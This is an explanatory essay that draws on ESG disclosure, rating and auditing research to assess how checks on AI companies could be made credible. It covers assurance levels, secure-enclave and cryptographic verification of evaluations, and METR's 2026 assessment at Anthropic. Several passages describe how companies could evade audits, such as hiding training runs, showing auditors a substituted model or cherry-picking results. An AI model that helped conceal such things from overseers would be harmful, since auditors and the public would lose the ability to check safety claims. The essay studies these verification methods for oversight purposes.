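Companies' talk about climate is sometimes followed by action. Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2022, revised March 2026), in *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, studied what managers at 4,921 companies said about climate on calls with investors between 2002 and 2024. Companies whose managers talked about climate more than the companies' ordinary characteristics would predict later cut their carbon emissions more.

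The prediction was strongest for unscripted answers to investors' questions. It was also stronger in industries that already had the technology to cut emissions. The cuts took longer to appear in energy and other difficult sectors, and Dzieliński and colleagues attribute the delay more to slow implementation than to pure greenwashing.

Share prices fell in response to this talk, so talking about climate has a cost for managers and is not cheap talk in the economists' sense. That cost does not fully explain why the talk was predictive, because the largest falls followed prepared remarks by energy companies, while the best predictions came from unscripted answers. Perhaps managers who can answer detailed questions without notes have been working on the problem.

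This suggests that AI safety indices could make more use of what executives say in interviews and testimony. The Future of Life Institute's staff collect both, but most of the indicators concern written documents. An executive's answer to a hostile question from someone who knows the subject may reveal more than a policy that lawyers have edited. The evidence comes from thousands of companies, though, and a reviewer judging only nine AI executives by their answers might end up rewarding charm.

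### Ratings that follow the amount of disclosure

Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, found little sign that ESG raters weighed what companies disclosed against what they did. They first compared 147 investment funds that advertise a concern for ESG issues with 2,428 ordinary funds run by the same institutions between 2010 and 2018. They measured companies' conduct by carbon emissions and federal records of labour, environmental and consumer law violations.

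Companies in the ESG funds broke labour laws more often and paid larger environmental fines than companies in the ordinary funds. Their direct emissions were no lower, and their indirect emissions, such as those from electricity and suppliers, were higher. The ESG funds did hold more companies that voluntarily disclosed emissions. They also held companies with higher ESG scores, so the funds seem to have chosen companies by their scores.

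Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that the scores rose with the quantity of a company's voluntary disclosures but did not track its compliance record or its actual emissions. A company could improve its score by publishing its emissions, whether they were high or low.

The conduct measures have weaknesses. Large companies disclose more and have more workplaces for inspectors to visit. A typical labour fine was under $20,000, so many violations were probably minor. Only about a fifth of North American companies in the emissions database disclosed their figures, and the data vendor estimated the rest. These flaws could hide a modest link between scores and conduct, but hardly a strong one.

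In AI safety too, companies that disclose more tend to get higher grades. Eight companies have both a grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and a score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure. The correlation between the two is a little above 0.8 (calculated from the published scores), where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together exactly and 0 would mean no relation.

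We would see this if the institute's reviewers were mostly grading openness, if careful companies were more open, or if large companies with many staff did better at both care and openness. The ESG researchers could separate these explanations by looking at fines and emissions. Nobody has a comparable record for AI companies, and eight data points would be too few to settle much anyway.

### Why raters disagree

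Credit raters judge how likely a borrower is to default, and their ratings have a correlation of 99%. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters' ratings of the same 924 companies and found far less agreement.

| Rating | Average correlation between pairs of raters |
|---|---|
| Credit | 0.99 |
| ESG, overall | 0.54 |
| Environmental part | 0.53 |
| Social part | 0.42 |
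| Governance part | 0.30 |

The correlation between pairs of raters' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Raters can disagree because they cover different subjects, weight them differently, or measure the same subject differently. For example, one rater may judge a company's treatment of workers by how many quit and another by how many sue.

Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. This let them attribute 56% of the disagreement between raters to differences in measurement, 38% to differences in coverage, and only 6% to differences in weights.

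The split depends partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had treated only identical indicators as comparable, all the disagreement would have counted as differences in coverage. A second sorting scheme, from a body that sets sustainability standards, gave results consistent with the first.

Debates about AI safety indices are often about weights, such as whether existential risk should count as much as present harms. If AI indices resemble ESG ratings, agreeing on weights would remove little of the disagreement between indices. Giving less weight to signatures and policies might still make an index more accurate, since raters can agree with each other and all be wrong.

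Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in the others, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI safety reviewer who admires a company's research might also grade its whistleblowing policy generously. The Future of Life Institute could let others check for this by publishing each reviewer's grades without names, but it keeps the grades confidential.

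Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The published version reports the same result within individual companies over time, and when a new law forced companies to disclose. That makes it less likely that the result arises only because complicated companies disclose more and are harder to rate.

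Raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. Two raters can easily agree that a company has a safety policy. But if the company reports six injuries for every thousand workers, one rater may compare that with its industry and the other with its record last year, and they may reach opposite verdicts. The AI reviewers had the same problem when they split over whether an absence of reported whistleblowing incidents was good news.

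This creates a bad incentive for index designers. An index looks more reliable when its reviewers agree, and they will agree most readily about whether a document exists. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG* notes that ESG measurement has historically emphasised companies' activities rather than their results. A designer who wanted consistent AI safety grades could likewise end up rewarding paperwork without intending to.

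Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose the remedy of making every ESG rater use the same method, because it would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate and researchers would have little reason to improve. They also think the existing scores contain some information, especially about stock returns. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standardising what companies disclose but not how raters interpret it.

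### Companies that improved after a bad grade

Even a flawed rating might push companies to behave better. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies and the environmental ratings of KLD, one of the six raters in Berg's study. KLD had expanded the set of companies it rated, so they could compare newly rated companies with others. Companies that received poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than companies that received better ratings or none. The improvement came mostly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

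This is the best evidence that a scorecard can change practice as well as documents, because the outcome measured was physical pollution rather than another score. But the effect may depend on what the scorecard rates. In an earlier study, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) found that KLD's lists of environmental *concerns* summarised companies' past pollution fairly well, while its lists of environmental *strengths* did not predict pollution or violations. A company with a poor KLD rating may therefore have had to pollute less to improve it, whereas a company that gets a poor AI safety grade for lacking a framework can improve its grade by writing one.

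Laws that require disclosure have also reduced emissions in some cases. From 2013 the United Kingdom required its listed companies to publish greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that the affected companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, with no significant change in gross profit margins.

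Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied American power plants. Since 2010, plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. Emission rates at these plants fell by about 7% relative to plants outside the programme. Kim and Lyon had found no significant change in carbon intensity among utilities that joined the voluntary registry, so in this industry mandatory reporting seems to have lowered emission rates where voluntary reporting did not.

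Part of the improvement came from companies shifting emissions from plants in the programme to plants they owned outside it, which did not have to report. Similarly, if a disclosure rule covered only models on public sale, an AI company could do its riskier work with models it used internally.

Some facilities respond more than others to mandatory disclosure. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of American facilities after the government added chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of factories' toxic emissions. Facilities near their company's headquarters improved faster, and those of privately held companies did better than those of listed ones. But Yang and colleagues found that among power plants, those of listed companies responded more. These conflicting results make it hard to predict whether Anthropic's stock market listing will make it respond more to published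 grades.

### Inaccurate reports under a mandate

A law can require a company to report a figure without ensuring that the figure is right. Factories supply their own figures for the Toxics Release Inventory, and many estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked these figures in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*.

One check compared factories' reported emissions with readings from the government's own air monitors. If factories in an area report a large fall in emissions of a chemical, nearby monitors should record lower concentrations, but the monitors often did not record a fall of similar size.

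The other check used Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent figures, or round them carelessly, tend to break this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton found that the monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid followed the pattern, but the factories' reports for these two heavily regulated chemicals did not.

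Neither check proves that any particular factory lied. Wind can carry pollution away from a monitor, and an honest estimate from a standard formula may contain odd digits. But together, the checks show that a legal duty to report was not enough to produce reliable numbers. Paid auditors do not always solve the problem either, as in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they worked for the plants they inspected.

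AI companies' test results would be harder to check in this way. Each company publishes a few dozen figures for a new model, far too few for a test of leading digits, and there is no equivalent of a public pollution monitor to check them against.

### Tonnes of carbon and levels of safety

Most of the studies that exposed misleading disclosures relied on a physical quantity. Kim and Lyon could calculate a utility's carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel records because burning a tonne of a given coal releases a known amount. They could add up the emissions from all the utility's plants and compare the total with the previous year's or another company's. Marquis and Toffel could compare different pollutants because Trucost had assigned a dollar value to the damage from each, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas.

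AI safety has no such unit. To add together a refusal rate, a score for protecting model weights and the quality of a whistleblowing channel, someone has to decide how much each should count. A reader can count how many of the Future of Life Institute's indicators a company has answered, which corresponds to the railway's 81%, but cannot say what share of the danger those answers cover, which would correspond to its 51%.

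A unit of measurement would not be enough by itself. Carbon emissions have one, but the ESG scores that Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined did not track emissions. Raters agreed no more about the environmental part of ESG than about ESG as a whole. An AI index could make the same mistake if it gave a point for publishing an available number, such as the share of known jailbreaks that succeed or the number of break-ins per thousand cybersecurity tests, and ignored the number's size.

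Pollution is also continuous, so a factory that neglects its filters will emit more this month. The worst harms from AI would be rare, so years without one are weak evidence about a company's safeguards. The British and American mandates covered pollution that companies produced every day and could reduce gradually. A rule requiring AI companies to publish their probability of causing a catastrophe would produce only opinions.

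The small number of AI companies also makes the research harder. Marquis and Toffel had 4,750 companies, enough to separate the effects of size, industry and country, while the Future of Life Institute grades only nine. If the best-graded company had the fewest serious incidents, it could easily be a coincidence, and researchers might need many editions of the index to find out.

The closest equivalents to the utilities' fuel records may be records that other people keep for their own reasons. A company that has had a break-in has server logs, a cloud provider knows how much computing power a customer used and when, and an outside tester has its own copy of the results. None of these records would measure how safe a company is, but each could contradict a specific claim in its report.

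## What a check must do to make claims credible

A server log or a cloud provider's bill can contradict a company's safety claim. This will influence what the company writes only if someone is likely to compare the record with the claim, and if the company would lose enough when they differ.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a company would gain *g* from a false claim, but has a probability *p* of being caught and punished, which would make it lose *F*. Its average loss from lying is *pF*, so lying brings no net gain on average if *pF* is at least *g*.

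Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, make the same comparison for companies that publicise their environmental successes and hide their failures. Their probability, *p*, is the chance that a campaign group investigates a company, finds proof and then runs a campaign that hurts it. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, *p* is 10%.

Now suppose an AI company would win contracts worth $50 million by falsely claiming that outsiders had tested its model before release.

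| Chance that someone catches and punishes the company | Smallest penalty that deters the lie |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

If the law capped the penalty at $1 million, even certain detection would not deter this lie, because the company would still gain $49 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the cap would deter only lies worth $100,000 or less.

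Fines are only part of *F*, since exposure may also drive away customers and staff. If the company would lose $60 million of business after exposure, a check that always caught the lie would deter it whatever the cap on fines, but a check that caught it one time in ten would not.

More frequent checks can replace larger penalties. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing the lie, ten independent checks have a 65% chance of exposing it, which cuts the necessary penalty from $500 million to about $77 million. The reduction disappears if the company has hidden the evidence in a way that defeats all ten.

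Unreliable checks need larger penalties because they also punish honest companies. If a check penalizes 25% of false claims and 5% of true ones, lying raises the risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points. The penalty then has to be $250 million to offset a $50 million gain from lying.

### Three effects of a check

Deterrence is one of three ways in which a check can make a company's documents more informative.

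When a company says its safeguards resist jailbreaks, readers cannot tell whether this is true. A signed result from an outside laboratory would be verifiable evidence, so Grossman's argument would apply and readers could start to treat a missing signature as bad news. An outside test may also reveal something the company did not know.

Occasional inspections make exaggeration riskier for a company, even if it still writes its own claims. In Kartik's model, companies exaggerate less when lying has worse consequences for them.

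**Showing that the company holds evidence.** An inspector who hasn't seen a test's result could still confirm that the company ran the test. The company could then no longer hide a bad result by letting readers think it never ran the test. As in Dye's model, fewer companies would stay silent once readers knew that the evidence existed.

### How the threat of an audit can silence a company

Penalties for false or one-sided claims also give companies a reason to stay silent, because a company that claims nothing cannot be penalized for its claims. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, campaigners punish a company that reports a success while hiding a failure, but not a company that reports nothing.

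Suppose a company has two safeguards, and readers think each has a 75% chance of working. They give the company one point for each safeguard that works. The company has tested both and knows that one works and the other fails, so a complete report would earn it one point. Readers don't know which tests a company has run. With audits, the expected penalty for publishing only the successful test is one point.

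| Chance that a company has tested any given safeguard | What it publishes without audits | What it publishes with audits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Only the success, for a rating of 1.60 | Nothing, for a rating of 1.16 |
| 80% | Only the success, for a rating of 1.38 | Both results, for a rating of 1.00 |

The ratings follow from the model's formulas. Audits end one-sided reports in both rows, but in the first row the company responds by publishing nothing, so the public no longer sees even the good results. Readers in that row usually assume that a silent company doesn't have test results, so silence earns a higher rating than publishing both the good and the bad. In the second row, 80% of safeguards have test results, so readers are more suspicious of silence. A silent company would get a rating of only 0.75, so the company publishes everything.

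Companies go silent when they have good reputations and poor information about themselves. Readers already expect good results from them, so they gain little by reporting a success. Companies with bad reputations are more likely to respond to audits by disclosing in full.

Lyon and Maxwell therefore want governments to encourage environmental management systems, procedures for tracking a company's own pollution. Once outsiders know that a company has such a system, they stop accepting ignorance as an excuse for its silence, so managers in the model have no reason to install one voluntarily. The equivalent for AI would be a register in which every company had to record each safety test it started, whatever the outcome.

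The historical evidence fits the model only loosely. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny, but a longer section is not necessarily more candid.

### Certifiers that profit by revealing little

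The argument so far assumes that the checker is honest and publishes whatever it finds. A certifier that wants to make money may be dishonest and withhold findings. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, in a range of markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

Suppose companies' safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a single certifier can discover any company's level. If it publishes exact levels, its fee works like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, and companies with safety levels below twice the fee don't get certified. The certifier earns the most by charging 0.25, which half of companies pay, so it earns 0.125 per company in the market.

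Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every company that pays. If readers assume the worst about any company without one, they rate every certified company at the average, 0.5, and each company will pay up to 0.5 for the certificate. The certifier earns four times as much, but its certificate gives readers no information about how the companies differ.

Changing how certifiers charge is not enough to make their claims credible. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators blamed credit rating agencies' practice of charging more for better ratings, and some proposed flat fees paid in advance. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier restricted to a flat fee can earn just as much by disclosing less precisely, for example by giving some weak and strong sellers the same certificate. Regulators of AI auditors'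 fees would therefore also need to regulate what the auditors publish.

Companies that choose their own tests similarly prefer coarse results. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) predict in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests will tend to dominate such markets, and that a public authority could do better by raising the pass mark. An AI company that picks its own evaluators has some of the same freedom to choose its tests.

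Lizzeri's result has limits, since he also showed that competition can lead to certifiers revealing everything they know. He also treated quality as fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that a certifier must reveal some information to give producers a reason to invest in quality. If every company gets the same certificate, none gains from becoming safer.

Pass/fail results can inform readers better than exact grades if they persuade more companies to take part, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades*. Suppose an audit costs a company the equivalent of 0.4 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Only companies above 0.8 would pay for an exact grade. With a pass mark of 0.5, readers rate a company that passes at 0.75, which leaves it 0.35 after the cost. They rate a company without a certificate at 0.25, so every company above 0.5 takes part. Readers' average squared error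 is 0.021 with pass/fail results, compared with 0.043 with exact grades.

### When auditors stopped working for the plants

The best evidence on dishonest checkers comes from Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, because no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

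Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were therefore probably reporting some measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. To test the honesty of ordinary audits, they sent a second team to measure the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors reported 7% of readings for particulates, a major air pollutant, above the legal limit, while the second team found 59% above it. Auditors also reported 73% of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the second team found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant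 within the limit.

About half of the plants came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

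These changes affected every part of the deterrence condition. Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain by favoring a plant. Repeat visits raised the chance of detection, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the old results were not simply the work of a few bad firms.

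The reform also cut the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants had reason to care about an honest report because the regulator could cut off their electricity and water, and about one in ten had a utility disconnected in the year before the study.

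Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, which suggests that paying for accuracy mattered by itself. Some dishonesty survived under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the second team's measurements.

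In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, because they compete to supply information that readers value. This did not happen in Gujarat's competitive audit market. Plants there needed only an acceptable report to file with the regulator, so auditors competed on price and leniency. AI auditors could face either kind of market, depending on whether their clients want to convince sceptical customers or meet a requirement.

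A repeat test may be easier to arrange in AI than at a smokestack, because a saved copy of a model does not change from day to day. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms in each year of the experiment, while few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and some of those organisations depend on a handful of companies for access.

### Four levels of assurance

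How much an audit can detect also depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident an auditor can be. The higher levels rely less on the company's own statements. The last column gives the paper's estimates of when each level would be practical.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness |
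|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safety filters off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
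| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

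Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January, and the dates for them depended on significant investment beginning soon. Level 3 needs ways to track every large training run, and level 4 needs hardware whose past activity can be verified. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

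After a level 1 audit, the auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit may expose dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it cannot detect intentional concealment. The chance *p* of catching a well-hidden lie is close to zero, so no realistic penalty would deter it.

At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and interview staff about how the company really makes decisions. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they could still miss a secret training run.

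Auditors at level 3 would look for undeclared activities through compute accounting, which means adding up a company's computing power and checking that its declared activities explain all of it. Level 4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat, such as governments verifying a treaty. It would include bounties for whistleblowers who reveal unexplained computing power.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study whole companies because a favourable report on one product can mislead. A company's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while a more capable model used inside the company has few. A report can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse automatically after such a change.

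They also say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow. Auditors would then be instructed to be as suspicious as Grossman's apple buyers, so the suspicion would no longer depend on each reader's judgment.

The proposal applies some of the lessons from Gujarat. From level 3 upwards, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Levels 1 and 2 don't require this. Level 2 does have stricter independence rules than level 1, including waiting periods for staff who move between companies and auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if companies adopted the levels.

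### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Some checks stall because evaluators won't share their questions and companies won't share their model weights. Evaluators want to keep the questions secret so that companies cannot train models on them.

A company can make claims about its model credible by having the model tested in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory and produces an attestation, a signed digital fingerprint of the software inside. The company and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with the one they get by building the same software from public code. If the fingerprints match, the company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions. The enclave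 runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The test kept the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from the evaluators. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work.

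Evaluators still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust it not to conspire with the cloud provider. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators depended on the chip makers not helping Google. They also relied on the software inside the enclave having no serious flaws.

An attestation can also connect a published score to the model that people use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that records fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions in a public log next to the result. A user can later ask for proof that an answer came from the model that earned the score. This would expose a company that gave auditors one model and customers another. Their prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics chip, and using a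 secure enclave roughly doubled that. They expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require far more computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation it proves. One such system took about 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

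Anchuri and colleagues propose a spot check instead of a full proof. The provider commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, and the checker follows a few random paths through it from the answer back to the question. This takes milliseconds, but it is less certain to detect a substituted model than a full proof, which is nearly certain to. Even if each check caught a substituted model only 1% of the time, 500 independent checks would catch it with a probability above 99%. They recommend the method for providers who face penalties when caught, so the deterrence condition applies to it directly. It is meant to detect models that behave very differently, and it might miss a small but dangerous change.

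None of these methods stops a company from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of its models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published the best score. If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each score by about two points, the best score will be about four points too high on average. An enclave could still truthfully attest to that score. A public log that recorded every test before anyone knew its result would let readers count the attempts.

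*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that attestation needs the provider's active participation, so an outsider cannot use it if the company refuses to help. Running commercial AI services with attestation would also require a system for managing cryptographic keys that did not exist when the paper appeared in May.

### Matching the check to the claim

Different claims need different checks, and a technical proof can reach only some of them.

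| Claim | Check that could reach it | What the check could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A test result, such as "our model did not help volunteers plan a biological attack" | A second team repeats the test on the same model. For tests that run automatically, an enclave attests to the score | Whether the test was hard enough, and how many other tests the company ran |
| A staffing figure, such as "40 people work full-time on safety" | An auditor compares payroll records with staff interviews | Whether those people can delay a release |
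| A security measure, such as "only 20 employees can copy our model weights" | An auditor reads the access logs, and hired attackers try to get in | Weaknesses that the attackers did not find |
| A promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous | Compute accounting shows whether training stopped, and an outside body decides whether the condition was met | Whether the company will keep the promise, until the time comes |

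An auditor has to talk to a company's employees to check how many there are and what they are free to say, because hardware cannot verify either. Payroll records are a useful comparison because the company keeps them for tax and accounting reasons.

A promise is harder still to check. An auditor might find an internal plan or a budget for a promised pause, which would show that the company had thought about it, but the company could still change its mind.

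The company in the earlier example would lose 100 units by pausing and 30 by openly withdrawing its pledge. More frequent inspections would not help, because the company withdraws openly. A penalty would help if the company could not escape it by withdrawing. Suppose the company deposits a bond worth 80 with a bank and forfeits it if training continues past the agreed point, whatever the company has said in the meantime. It would then lose 110 by continuing, so it would pause. The smallest bond that works is 70, or 140 if outsiders have only an even chance of proving that the model crossed the threshold. Vague thresholds therefore require larger bonds, because they make a breach harder to prove. Gujarat's regulator used a similar tool. In the year before the experiment began, about 3% of the plants in it had posted bank guarantees against their future environmental performance.

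Alternatively, outsiders could decide on a pause and enforce it. An independent evaluator could judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, and a regulator or cloud provider could then cut off the computing power for further training, as Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The company's losses from pausing would no longer matter, because the company would not be making the decision. But whoever enforces the pause needs a reason to do so. A cloud provider that earns money from the company's training runs would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the plant it audits.

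## The checks AI companies face at the end of 2026

How much a check can deter a company depends on who picks the checker, what the checker can see, who decides what the public learns, and what happens to the company after a bad finding. At the end of 2026, AI companies face checks from evaluators they invited, auditors they promised to hire, a few governments and their own employees. METR's study of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far.

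### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly two years of progress in one year.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

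METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Outsiders who look only at product launches miss these models, which may already be helping to build their successors. METR relied on records and interviews and, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The report's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and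 an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this was substantially uncertain. These conclusions also rest on internal evidence that the public cannot see.

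### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already written in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

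The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers probably took it to mean that the threshold was some way off. A reader as suspicious as Grossman's apple buyers might have guessed the number, because a company at 1.3 would have had good reason to say "not yet by a factor of 1.5". METR said the report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

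No index reviewer could have caught this, because catching it required reading both versions. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low.

METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This also makes METR's finding somewhat more credible than if it had confirmed what the team already believed.

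### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down.

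Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that withholding the details made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they were commercially sensitive.

This is the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, with a safety argument added. It is plausible here because an account of which research tasks AI speeds up, and by how much, would help a competitor decide where to use it. That could speed up the race, which is one of the dangers safety specialists worry about. But a company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

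A labelled redaction is still much better than disclosing nothing. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad results because readers don't know whether the results exist. Readers of METR's assessment know that the redacted evidence exists, roughly what it concerns, and that an outsider read it and drew a conclusion. But they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible ones. The team was not unanimous, so other experts might have read the same data differently.

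Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, so even a colleague of the evaluators could not check one of their most important judgments.

### How independent METR was

METR's methods and conclusions were its own, but Anthropic chose METR and could decline individual requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the decision is not clear evidence of what the check would have found. The split would have been unusually useful to outsiders because computing records are hard to fake, while any company can say that safety is a priority.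 Outsiders know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

The plants in Gujarat paid their own auditors, but METR does not need fees from the companies it studies. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on the companies for access, however, and notes that criticising redactions could affect this in future. An AI company can punish a strict evaluator by not inviting it back, much as a Gujarati plant could punish a strict auditor by hiring another one.

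People also move between evaluators and AI companies. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, and METR disclosed the matter.

The bad finding had no automatic consequence. Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its threshold, but it had already warned investors that this might happen soon. METR's assessment may therefore have hastened the announcement or made no difference. Cotra had read METR's figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic pointed to its future models. No outside body had the job of deciding who was right.

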